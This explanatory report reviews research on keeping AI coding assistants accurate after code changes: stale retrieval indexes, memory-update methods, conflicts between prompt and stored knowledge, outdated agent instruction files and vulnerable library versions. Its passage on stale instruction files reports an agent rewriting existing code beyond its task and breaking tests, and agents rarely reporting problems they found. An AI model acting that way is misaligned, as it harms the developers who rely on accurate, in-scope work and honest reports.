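Hu and Ramachandran tested the effect of labels in the prompt. They gave the models an old and a current item without labels, both items with a date and source for each, or only the current item. The table shows the share of correct answers.

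| Qwen3 model | No labels | Dates and sources | Old item removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Labels helped every model, but removing the old item helped more, especially for the small models. The researchers removed it themselves, so the last column shows what a system could achieve if it always identified the old item.

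Mentioning an old value can reduce accuracy even when the wording is clear. In a separate test by Yadav, a small coding model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when it received only current values, but 84.6% when each value came with its history, in the form "was A; is now B". *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that the format of the history also matters. A memory system scored 72 out of 81 when it displayed replaced entries with their dates, and 79 out of 81 when the history was part of ordinary prose.

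A change summary that includes a function's old name is easier to retrieve when a developer still uses that name, but the model may then repeat the old name in its answer. A team could store old names as search terms and leave them out of the text added to the prompt. None of these studies tested this.

### Keeping the index in step with the code

An index of code stores an embedding for each function and, in many systems, a copy of its text. An outdated embedding affects whether the retriever finds the function, while an outdated copy gives the model the wrong code. Avoiding outdated copies takes little computation if the index stores each function's location instead of its text and the application reads the current file when a question arrives. Updating the embeddings takes more.

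In *Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 8,936 updates to 2,366 functions in ten repositories to see whether replacing a function's old embedding changed which correct functions appeared in the top ten results. When the embedding had moved far and the function appeared often in results, replacing it changed the results for 23% to 56% of functions, depending on the repository. When the embedding had moved little and the function had not appeared in any results, replacing it made no difference in six of the seven repositories with such functions, and changed the results for 11.8% of them in the seventh.

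Zhao and colleagues tried to predict which functions needed updating first. Counting a function's past substantial changes worked better than choosing at random or by recency, and adding three other signals didn't help further. They also found that a function's embedding can be reused without risk if its text is the same as when it was last indexed. Developers often undo their own changes, so this saved 49.2% of the work in one repository. A program can check whether the text is the same by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text.

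An index rebuilt after every commit can still return outdated text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edits a function without committing the change, so the index, though correct for the latest commit, returns the old signature. Two agents can also start from the same commit and make different edits, so the same text may be current for only one of them. The guide recommends recording which state of the repository each result came from and refusing results from an obsolete state. Any cache of earlier search results needs the same check, or it will keep returning old text after the index has been rebuilt.

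When a retrieval system withholds an outdated result, the model still lacks the current one. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that withholding it mainly replaces a confident but outdated call with a failure that is easier to notice. An agent can then open the current file, provided the system reports why the search returned nothing.

### Replacing old entries when new ones arrive

If the team in the earlier calculation deleted every outdated text, retrieval would return only the new text for the 25 questions that had returned both, and nothing for the 15 that had returned only the old one. With Qwen's scores, at least six more answers out of 100 would be correct, and the roughly 19 old calls would disappear. The gain could be larger, because old texts would no longer take up places in the results.

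The difficulty is deciding what to delete. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, introduced an early method called ERASE, which stores knowledge as single facts. When a new document arrives, it works as follows:

1. The retriever finds the stored facts most similar to the document.
2. A language model decides whether the document supports each fact, leaves it unchanged or makes it false.
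3. The model rewrites each false fact if it can infer a true version, and otherwise marks it as false.
4. The model extracts new facts from the document and adds them.

On questions about a stream of news articles, ERASE ended 13 points ahead of ordinary retrieval with Mixtral 8x7B and about 6 points ahead with Llama 3 8B. For facts that had changed at least twice in invented conversations, it raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.9% with Mixtral and from 55.2% to 65.2% with Llama. Accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 2 to 4 points, mostly because ERASE splits the text into single facts rather than because it rewrites them. Mixtral reached 75.7% on the repeatedly changed facts when it was given the whole conversation in its prompt instead.

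When a change had unstated consequences, ERASE did no better than storing single facts without editing them. For example, if Bob changes jobs, Jane is no longer his colleague. ERASE's retriever looked for facts similar to the new document and often missed facts that the change affected. In a repository, ERASE might update the description of `send_report` but miss a guide to the nightly job that calls it.

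Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM, a newer system, also searches for facts that a change could affect indirectly. It marks each affected entry as current, outdated or unresolved before any question arrives. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with an outdated assumption. CUPMEM scored only 32% with the easier histories and 43% with the harder ones on ordinary requests that depended on the change.

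Many software facts are easy to identify, such as the default value of a particular setting, so a program can replace the old value by rule. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested this on changes to code, configuration, dependencies and programming interfaces. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value for 15% to 40% of questions with ordinary retrieval and for 0% to 3% when a rule had removed the old entries. Using similarity to decide which entries to replace was unreliable.

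In Yadav's test on 130 software changes, the same approach raised accuracy from 61.5% to 98.5%. Yadav's company develops the memory system, and the model that judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote them.

Accuracy then fell to 10.8% when the system read the old statements a second time, because it treated each one as a new change and restored the old value. A rule against restoring replaced values brought accuracy back to 97.7%, but the same rule would block a genuine reversal, such as the team's decision to restore Monday's version of `send_report`. Whether an old statement is reread or a change is reversed, the system receives the old value, the new value and then the old value again. The right answer differs between the two cases, so no rule that uses only the values and their order can always be correct.

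Git records every change, so a repository has the missing information. A system can accept a commit as evidence of a change, and treat an old document that an agent opens as a record of the past.

Replacement by rule also covers only some software changes. Yadav's earlier processing had found a clean replacement of one value by another in only 130 of 707 bug fixes. When a function's behavior changes, there may be no single value to replace. In 40 invented examples of such changes, the model answered none of the questions correctly when given an outdated summary and 97.5% correctly when given the current source code. For these changes, a program can discard a file's summary as soon as the file changes and give the model the code until a new summary is ready.

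## Why does a model shown the right update still give the old answer?

Even when the retriever returns only the current text, the model may not use it. Wu and colleagues give an example with an invented change to `math.degrees`, a Python function that converts radians to degrees. They told Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct that a new argument, `input_unit`, let the function convert gradians as well, and asked for a program that handled both units. The model's response didn't use the argument. It set out its own conversion instead, which multiplied gradians by 90/200 rather than the correct 180/200. Similarly, a model with Tuesday's summary in its prompt can still write `send_report(user)`.

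### How the old call wins

After writing `send_report(user`, a model can add a closing bracket, which completes Monday's call, or a comma, which begins Tuesday's. Training on Monday's code favours the bracket, and the summary in the prompt favours the comma. If these were the only two options, the probability of the comma would be:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(h − u))
```

Here *h* is the score that habit adds to the bracket, and *u* is the score the update adds to the comma. With invented values of *h* = 2 and *u* = 3, the model writes the new call 73% of the time. If it had seen the old call much more often in training, so that *h* = 4, it would write the new call 27% of the time with the same prompt.

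A clear summary with the new signature should raise *u*, and so should asking about `send_report` directly instead of requesting a long script that uses it. Other text in the prompt can strengthen the habit, such as a file that still contains the old calls.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this on code. They had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights solve Python problems, and noted which functions and operators each solution used. They then gave the models the same problem again, adding that one of these was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. All three models usually kept using it. They kept operators most often, which is sensible because Python almost never removes one. Naming a replacement function did not help much. The largest model often used both the old function and the new one, and programs that switched were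 less likely to be correct than when the prompt named no replacement.

Ashik and colleagues found that models adopted updates far more often, but they prompted the models for an example of the updated function. Bae and colleagues mentioned the update in passing in a request about something else, which is closer to how developers usually work.

The same researchers found that whether a model accepts the prompt's version of a fact depends on how strongly it has stored its own. The models mostly kept their own answer when the prompt contradicted what they had learned about national capitals, but they mostly accepted the prompt's version of who had won an Olympic event, which appears much less often in training text.

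### Why do studies disagree on how often models follow the prompt?

Some experiments have found that models cling to stored answers, and others that they accept almost anything in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these experiments studied three different situations:

| Situation | What should mainly decide the answer |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains only a text that contradicts the stored answer | How coherent and convincing the text is |
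| The prompt also contains the stored answer, or support for it | How well the model knows the fact |
| The instructions name the source to use | The instructions |

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and paired each question with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the model received only the sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the sentence was presented as a new source that disagreed. In a further test on 100 questions, the model was told either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often the models adopted the answer in the sentence. Facts counted as obscure or well known according to their Wikipedia page views.

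| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

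All five models followed the document every time they were told to use only the document, so this instruction had the largest effect for most models. Four of the five were noticeably more likely to keep a well-known fact if they had already given it as an answer earlier in the conversation. Telling GPT-5.5 "you said" the old answer, when it had not actually said it in an earlier turn, had almost no effect.

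These questions were about films, books and people. Without the sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of them correctly, so many of the "stored answers" were guesses. If the pattern holds for code, a model that wrote `send_report(user)` earlier in a session will be harder to correct than one that receives the summary at the start. A developer could avoid this by opening a new session after an update.

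The three situations are useful for sorting experiments, but they explain the earlier results less well than Jeripity Venkata suggests. For one of those results, reported in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5, an early language model, to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. For example, they changed a passage about the First World War so that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Jeripity Venkata reports that models ignored such passages about 47% of the time. But in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) list the same result as 17% old answers, 47% answers from the passage, and the rest as other answers. The 47% therefore seems to be the share that followed the passage.

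Jeripity Venkata contrasts this with the 96% rate of following the prompt in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting wrong answers. The proposed explanation is that a swapped name leaves clues to the original, as when a passage calls London the capital of the United States and then mentions the Washington Monument. Xie and colleagues found support for this when they gave both kinds of passage to the same eight models. The models usually followed the fluent passages but often kept their stored answer when only the name had changed, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. A change summary could have the same flaw if it gave the new signature above an example of the old call.

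Newer models also sometimes keep the stored answer when a passage contains a swapped name. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini and three Qwen models did so in 33% to 47% of conflicts. These rates are probably too high, because the paper counted the stored answer as kept if its average probability per token exceeded 5%, even if the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability.

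Training matters as well as coherence. Chen and colleagues found that models given 100 passages rarely returned to the stored answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the amount of evidence, but training explains it better. Chen and colleagues also varied how many passages the model received in training. The table shows old answers as a share of all answers that matched either the old or the new name.

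| Passages per question in training | Passages per question in the test | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% |

A model trained with 100 passages in each prompt followed the prompt even when it contained only one passage. The likely reason is that a model learns to rely on its prompt if the prompt was usually useful in training. A set of 100 training passages contained the answer 88.7% of the time, while a single training passage contained it only 48.5% of the time.

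Jeripity Venkata also cites two studies for the difference between one text and several conflicting texts, but one of the references leads to Xie and colleagues' paper, which is the source of both results. On one set of questions, the eight models kept their stored answer an average of 5% of the time when given only two false passages. When one passage was false and the other supported the stored answer, the average was 54%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but an even split between two contradictory passages would also give about 50%. The bias is clearer for GPT-4, which kept its stored answer 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects.

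All of these experiments used artificial conflicts. Augenstein's lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) reports that such tests exaggerate how often models reject what is in the prompt, because texts returned by real searches seldom contradict the model so directly. But it also reports that facts that change often were the hardest to correct through the prompt.

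### When the weights hold both the old fact and the new one

So far the new fact has been only in the prompt, but a model trained on text from many years can also hold both versions in its weights and still prefer the old one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using 8,746 changes in who held a position, such as head of state, chief executive or football coach. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, none of which had been trained to follow instructions.

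For each change, they compared the probabilities of the two names with and without a date in the question. A case counted as a conflict if the preference switched:

```
Who is the head of state of X?               P(old name) > P(new name)
As of 2022, who was the head of state of X?  P(new name) > P(old name)
```

The model also had to give the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token with the date present, or a probability of about 5%. This removed cases where the model had probably never learned the new name. Between 28% and 66% of the changes passed, depending on the model, and 4% to 10% of those were conflicts. The models preferred the old name for more than half of all the changes, but only about 2% to 13% of those cases met every condition for a conflict, so most outdated answers had some other cause.

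The researchers then tried several ways of switching the answer in the conflict cases:

| Model | Conflicts | Date before the question | Asked for the most up-to-date fact | Targeted internal edit | Random internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 101 | 61% | 42% | 51% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 248 | 78% | 28% | 62% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 481 | 79% | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 596 | 81% | 19% | 38% | 31% |

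Including the date in the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of cases. But the researchers had selected these cases because a dated question already favoured the new name, and this test only reworded that question, so the result doesn't show how often a date would fix outdated answers in general. The general request for up-to-date facts did much worse, although a model trained to follow instructions might respond better.

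To find where the date took effect, the researchers ran each question with and without the date. They copied the model's internal state at the last token of the dated question into the undated one, one layer at a time. Copying at the most effective layer, usually near the end of the network, switched the answer in 72% to 85% of cases.

The targeted edit in the table uses the average difference that a date made to the model's internal state. A multiple of that average was added to the internal state for the undated question. This worked much better than a random change of the same size in the Qwen models, but only slightly better in Mistral and Llama. The evidence that a single direction in the internal state controls the preference is therefore strong for only half of the models.

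None of this provides a ready-made fix. A detector trained to recognise conflicts from the model's internal state did little better than guessing. The scores also compare only two names. When the models wrote freely, they often named nobody, and no method reliably produced the new name.

A fine-tuned model can similarly give the new call when asked directly but still write the old one in a script. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their score on changed code rose sharply when they trained directly against the old answer. Hossain and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models, but a team could use their method by asking the same question with and without naming the version. If the new call appears only when the question names the version, the model has learned the change but doesn't use it by default. The team could then train on more ordinary requests or add a preference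 against the old call.

### Getting the model to use the update

The easiest remedy is to name the version or date in the request. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a specific date works better than asking for current information. Naming either one can't help a model recall a change that happened after its training, and Cipollone and colleagues found that naming a library version did not improve models' choice of function from memory. With prompt updating, the summary supplies the missing fact, and the prompt can include an instruction to follow it.

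Asking the model to check its draft helped in Ashik and colleagues' tests. The check gives the model a second chance to compare each call with the documentation. Augenstein reports that no technique was best overall in a comparison of many ways to make models use their prompts, from simple instructions to changes inside the network.

Wu and colleagues' ReCode, from June 2025, trains the model to apply whatever update is in its prompt. They collected 1,786 real changes to nine Python libraries. For each change, they had GPT-4 write an old and a new version of a program, and five students with a software background checked the results. During training, the model receives the description of the change and the old program, and has to write the new one.

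ReCode uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program rewards each one for its format and its similarity to the correct version. Code with invalid syntax gets −2 for correctness. Otherwise the reward is:

```
reward = 3.5 × similarity − 1.5
```

Suppose the correct answer is just `send_report(user, format)`, which has 25 characters. The old call lacks eight of them, so its similarity is 1 − 8/25 = 0.68 under the usual definition, and its reward is 0.88. The new call gets 2. If six of the eight answers use the old call and two use the new one, the average reward is 1.16. Only the new call's reward is above this average, so training makes the new call more likely and the old call less likely.

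Giving partial credit worked better than rewarding only exact matches. With an exact-match reward, if no answer in a group matches exactly, all the valid answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Wu and colleagues tested the models on the invented changes in *CodeUpdateArena*, with the documentation in every prompt. The table compares their results for the better of two training algorithms with those for supervised fine-tuning on the same task.

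| Model | Training | Solved on first try | Solved within five tries | General coding (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3% | 74.0% | 84.1% |
| | Supervised | 69.4% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| | ReCode | 78.7% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5-7B | None | 59.1% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| | Supervised | 53.4% | 67.3% | 64.0% |
| | ReCode | 63.6% | 78.2% | 68.9% |

ReCode helped both models and lowered their general coding ability by only 2.4 points. With ReCode, the smaller Qwen model also outscored a 32-billion-weight version trained without it, which solved 75.7% on the first try. Of 20 questions that each involved several updates, the smaller model solved 12 (60%) on the first try, up from 7 (35%).

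The model was tested on changes that were not in its training set, so it had learned a general skill, as in the *NovelAPIBench* experiment that trained on other functions. However, a program counted as correct if it passed the tests, even if it avoided the new feature, so the gain doesn't show how much more often the model used the updates. The trained model did use the new argument in the `math.degrees` example.

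### What if the prompt is wrong?

Every update in Wu and colleagues' test was correct, so the results don't show whether ReCode makes a model more likely to accept a false one. Jeripity Venkata's sentences were all false, so the near-perfect rates of following them were also error rates. Xie and colleagues' models also made errors when they followed fluent passages that contradicted a correct stored answer. In a repository, the false text could be a summary that gives the new argument the wrong name.

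Suppose the prompt and the stored answer disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the share of these conflicts in which the prompt is right, and *f* the share in which the model follows it. If the model is equally likely to follow right and wrong prompts, its accuracy is:

```
accuracy = c × f + (1 − c) × (1 − f)
```

Let *f* be the share of conflicts in which the model follows the prompt. If 95% of updates are right, raising *f* from 70% to 98% raises accuracy from 68% to 93%, but the model rejects only 2% of the false updates instead of 30%. If only 40% of updates are right, the same change lowers accuracy from 46% to 40%. Following the prompt more often helps overall whenever the prompt is right in more than half of the conflicts, but it always leads to more errors when the prompt is wrong.

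Longpre and colleagues retrained their model with swapped passages added to the training set. This cut the old answers from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from that set, by the same measure as in the table from Chen and colleagues. With ordinary passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, probably because the model had been using its memory when the retrieved passage lacked the answer. Longpre and colleagues also point out that some tendency to keep the original answer may protect a model against planted falsehoods. Before the retraining, when they replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time.

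Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. This may work for a fact that has not changed, such as who directed an old film, but it is a poor test for a recent change to code, because a correct update conflicts with the model's stored answer just as a false one does. When told to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 would reject about 94% of correct updates if it treated them as it treated the false sentences.

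A better rule would depend on where the text came from. The application can tell the model to follow summaries that its own pipeline produced from the current commit, and to treat web pages and old documents as unverified. The summaries may still contain errors, which the model can't detect without the current code.

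## How do misleading answers reach developers after a code change, and what catches them?

Some wrong answers will get through whichever update method a team uses, and the harm they do depends largely on how soon somebody notices. After Tuesday's change to `send_report`, a model could mislead a developer in four ways, listed here from the most visible to the least:

1. **A path that no longer exists.** The model names `mail.py`. The developer can't open it and looks for the new location.
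2. **A call that fails.** The model writes `send_report(user)` without the required `format`. The error appears when the line runs, which in a nightly job may be hours later.
3. **A call that runs but does something different.** If `format` has a default value, the old call still works and customers start to receive PDFs.
4. **An outdated explanation.** The model explains that report emails contain plain text, which was true on Monday. A developer might then write a program that searches the text of those emails.

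Calls that still run and outdated explanations are the most dangerous misleading answers because neither produces an error message. The explanations are especially hard to catch because they contain no code to run, and a colleague or an old document may seem to confirm them since they used to be true.

In a real example from *Who Broke Me?* (2026), the `sample` function in the JavaScript library lodash used to return three random items when a program asked for three. After an upgrade, it ignored the number and returned one item. The old call still ran without an error because JavaScript doesn't check how many arguments a call passes. In another example, from *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), an update made a `sum` function more accurate, so its results no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. The same paper cites evidence that coding agents notice plausible wrong values far less often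 than explicit errors.

### Outdated instruction files

Many coding agents load an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Developers use it to describe how to test the project, where its parts are and which conventions to follow. An outdated line in this file reaches the model in every session, whereas a retriever returns an outdated snippet only for some questions.

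Outdated lines in instruction files are fairly common. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. It flagged 23.0% of the repositories for references to code that no longer existed, though only 32 of the 50 flagged references they inspected were clearly outdated.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when a project's instruction file disagrees with its code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed a different convention from the one the code followed, such as `print` instead of logging for status messages. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice.

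The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex CLI pointed it out in only 2 of 80 runs. It changed existing code to follow the file in 20 runs, and 17 of those broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction file reaching the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, which protects against attacks hidden in files and web pages. Xu and Wu therefore added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose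 to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

The sentence worked so well partly because the code was right in every project. If a team had adopted logging and updated its instruction file but not yet converted the old code, the same sentence would lead the agent to keep using `print`. The list of inconsistencies would at least alert the developer. Change summaries may have a similar problem, since an outdated summary placed among the instructions could override the current code that an agent opens. Xu and Wu did not test this.

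Deleting an outdated convention can be better than leaving it in place. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents chose the better of two coding practices. Agents chose it every time with a correct written standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with a standard that prescribed the worse practice.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three outdated lines from real repositories. Each line named a path that had moved. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs over 732 runs. The researchers left the line unchanged, deleted it or corrected it, and counted the runs in which the agent used the old path:

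| What the line described | Unchanged | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to run a group of tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| How to add a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Where to find a file that no task needed | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed an outdated line when their task led them to it. Deleting the line about adding a component didn't fully solve the problem, because some agents guessed the old folder from the code's layout.

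The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, but the outdated test command made their checks less reliable. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents passed its output to a second command that shortened it, and Claude Code recorded no error because the second command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this outdated line, the first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet also used 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the line was correct. That difference is tentative, and the researchers found no clear difference in effort for the other two lines or for Haiku.

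Agents found the right location in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path. They told the user about the outdated line in only 21 runs and never corrected it or suggested a correction. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the request was only to fix a bug, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

If an outdated line gives an old path, the path fails when the agent uses it, so the agent can recover. A line that gives an old convention is harder to notice because code that follows it still runs and can end up in the finished program.

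Longer documents go out of date in the same way. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation with 108,000 lines of C#, which Claude Code wrote with guidance from 34 documents about parts of the system. At least twice, an outdated document led the agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. One document still referred to old fields for characters' statistics, so the agent calculated damage in a way the project had abandoned. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

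Keeping the documents current took one to two hours a week. Vasilopoulos also wrote a program that reads recent Git commits at the start of each session and looks up which document covers each changed file. If the code has changed and its document hasn't, the program adds a warning to the prompt. It can't detect whether the change made the document wrong, so even correcting a code comment could trigger a warning. An unrelated edit to the document could prevent a necessary warning. Vasilopoulos gives no figures for the warnings' accuracy.

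### Old library versions as a security risk

Outdated knowledge can put users at risk even when the code works as intended. Models often name a version when they suggest a library, and old versions may have security holes that attackers know about. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python problems from Stack Overflow and required them to state a version beside each library they imported. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the solutions included at least one version with a publicly listed vulnerability.

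These figures include libraries for which a model gave no version. In those cases, the researchers assumed the latest release as of February 2026. This assumption makes little difference for GPT-5.4, which gave a version for 95% of libraries and included a vulnerable version in 46.2% of its solutions.

Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's training cutoff. The models still chose old versions, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023. The researchers attribute this to older versions appearing in far more of the training text. A model with a later cutoff may therefore not choose much newer versions.

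Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions reduced the share of affected solutions by at most 2.2 percentage points. Listing safer versions in the prompt reduced it to between 10.9% and 27.6%. On a separate set of tasks with tests, the list also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 7% to 46%, largely because many of the versions the model had chosen by itself would not install.

Replacing a vulnerable version can require other changes to the program. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major version number had known vulnerabilities, so a developer would have to move to a new major version, which is more likely to change how functions behave.

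### Does an agent that can read the code need updates?

An agent can read the new signature in `notify/mail.py` only if it opens the file, and it may rely on stored knowledge when choosing where to look. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers rewrote well-known repositories without changing what the programs did. The agents' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of their extra actions went into exploring the code and finding the right part. Some of their usual success therefore seems to come from familiarity with the repository, which becomes less useful when the code is reorganised.

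Searching the live files also uses more resources than it might seem. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. One searched an index by meaning and could open files. The other had no index and sent a separate agent to explore the files and return a short report.

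| Model | Correct with index | Correct with exploration | Cost per correct answer with index | Cost per correct answer with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |

Overall, the agents with an index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for the agents that explored the files instead. But 41.8% of the failures with exploration occurred when one agent handed work to the other, usually leading to a confident wrong answer, so part of the gap comes from dividing the work between two agents rather than from reading live files. The test also used fixed copies of the repositories, so the index never went out of date. Exploration would have an advantage in a repository that changes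 every hour, but this test couldn't measure it.

An agent can use both an index and text search. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 91 programming tasks and ran the same agent with and without an index. The agent could open files and search their text in both cases. It solved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it. A different agent that relied on text search solved 45.3%, which was not clearly different from the indexed agent's result, and cost $2.92 per solved task, compared with $2.30 for the indexed agent. The researchers work for SuperAGI, which develops the indexed agent.

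Letting a model write its own search queries also helps. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), an agent with only 1.7 billion weights made about two searches per problem and identified the right files more accurately than a single search that used the whole bug report as its query. The agent did better even though the researchers picked out the correct files from the single search's top ten results.

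Exploration takes a large share of an agent's tokens. *CodeGrep* (2026) reports that an agent with a 30-billion-weight model used an average of 631,000 tokens over 23 rounds for each problem it solved, with much of that spent on finding files. A cheaper model can do some of this work. *Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (Al Awad, 2026) found that cheaper models used 84% to 95% fewer tokens than the best explorer and kept about 78% to 94% of its score for placing a correct file in the top three.

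Change summaries add little to token use by comparison if the retriever selects only a few. An agent usually sends its whole conversation to the model again in each round, so ten summaries of 100 tokens would add about 23,000 tokens over 23 rounds, or less than 4% of what the agent used for the entire task. All 400 summaries from the earlier example would add 920,000 tokens, which is more than the agent used for the task, although caching would make most of them cheap.

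An agent that can read the current files probably has little need for training on each day's changes. Summaries can still direct it to the right file and explain what changed. For example, the current code shows that reports are PDFs by default, but not that they were plain text on Monday. The agent could also find the earlier default in Git, but only if it checks the history. An assistant that can't open files still needs either retrieved summaries or fine-tuning.

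### Checking the answer

A team can check answers automatically before a developer relies on them. The table shows which of the four errors each check would catch:

| Check | Old path `mail.py` | Old call, `format` required | Old call, new default | "Reports are plain text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and names exist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Type check | If the code imports it | Yes | No | No |
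| Tests | If a test imports it | If a test runs the call | If a test checks the format | No |
| Warning that the file has changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Letting the model decline | If it has doubts | If it has doubts | If it has doubts | If it has doubts |

**Paths and names.** The simplest check looks up every path and function name from the answer in the current snapshot. It would catch the old file names that fine-tuned models kept giving for Poetry. Treude and Baltes's checker similarly searches for each name in the code from when the instruction file was created and in the latest version. Some of its false alarms came from ordinary words that had once appeared in the code. Looking up names can't detect a wrong call to `send_report`, because the function's name hasn't changed.

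A type checker compares each call with the function's signature without running the program. It needs the signatures from the version the project uses. It rejects `send_report(user)` if the `format` parameter is required but accepts it if `format` has a default.

Passing a type check is weak evidence that a program works. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation of GPT-5.4, 77% of 724 programs passed the type check, but nearly half of those then failed their tests. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes rather than version problems. Another 8% of the 724 programs worked even though the type checker rejected them.

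Running tests against the installed version can catch a change in behaviour only if a test checks the behaviour that changed. A test that checks whether `send_report` sends an email would still pass after the default changes, but one that checks for plain text would fail.

Models do not reliably write the second kind of test. *BreakGuard* (2026) found that model-written tests for library upgrades mostly detected changes that caused errors and rarely checked for altered behaviour. The prompt included the code but not the expected results, so the model had to infer them. A model with outdated knowledge might write a test that requires the old behaviour. Agents can also preserve old behaviour when they repair code. In *Update from Hell* (2026), some repairs after a database upgrade kept the old handling of numbers that had grown too large, and hidden tests detected the problem.

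Change summaries could help by supplying the cases to test. *Accepted but Wrong* describes an earlier study in which few wrong repairs passed once the checks included one unusual input based on the release note. Reviewers objected that the researchers had written these inputs themselves and made them similar to the hidden ones.

Even when tests exist, they miss a lot. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study in which 29.6% of the fixes that passed a benchmark's tests behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. They also recommend treating a run with no tests as a failure. This would have caught the empty test runs in their experiment, but they did not test it.

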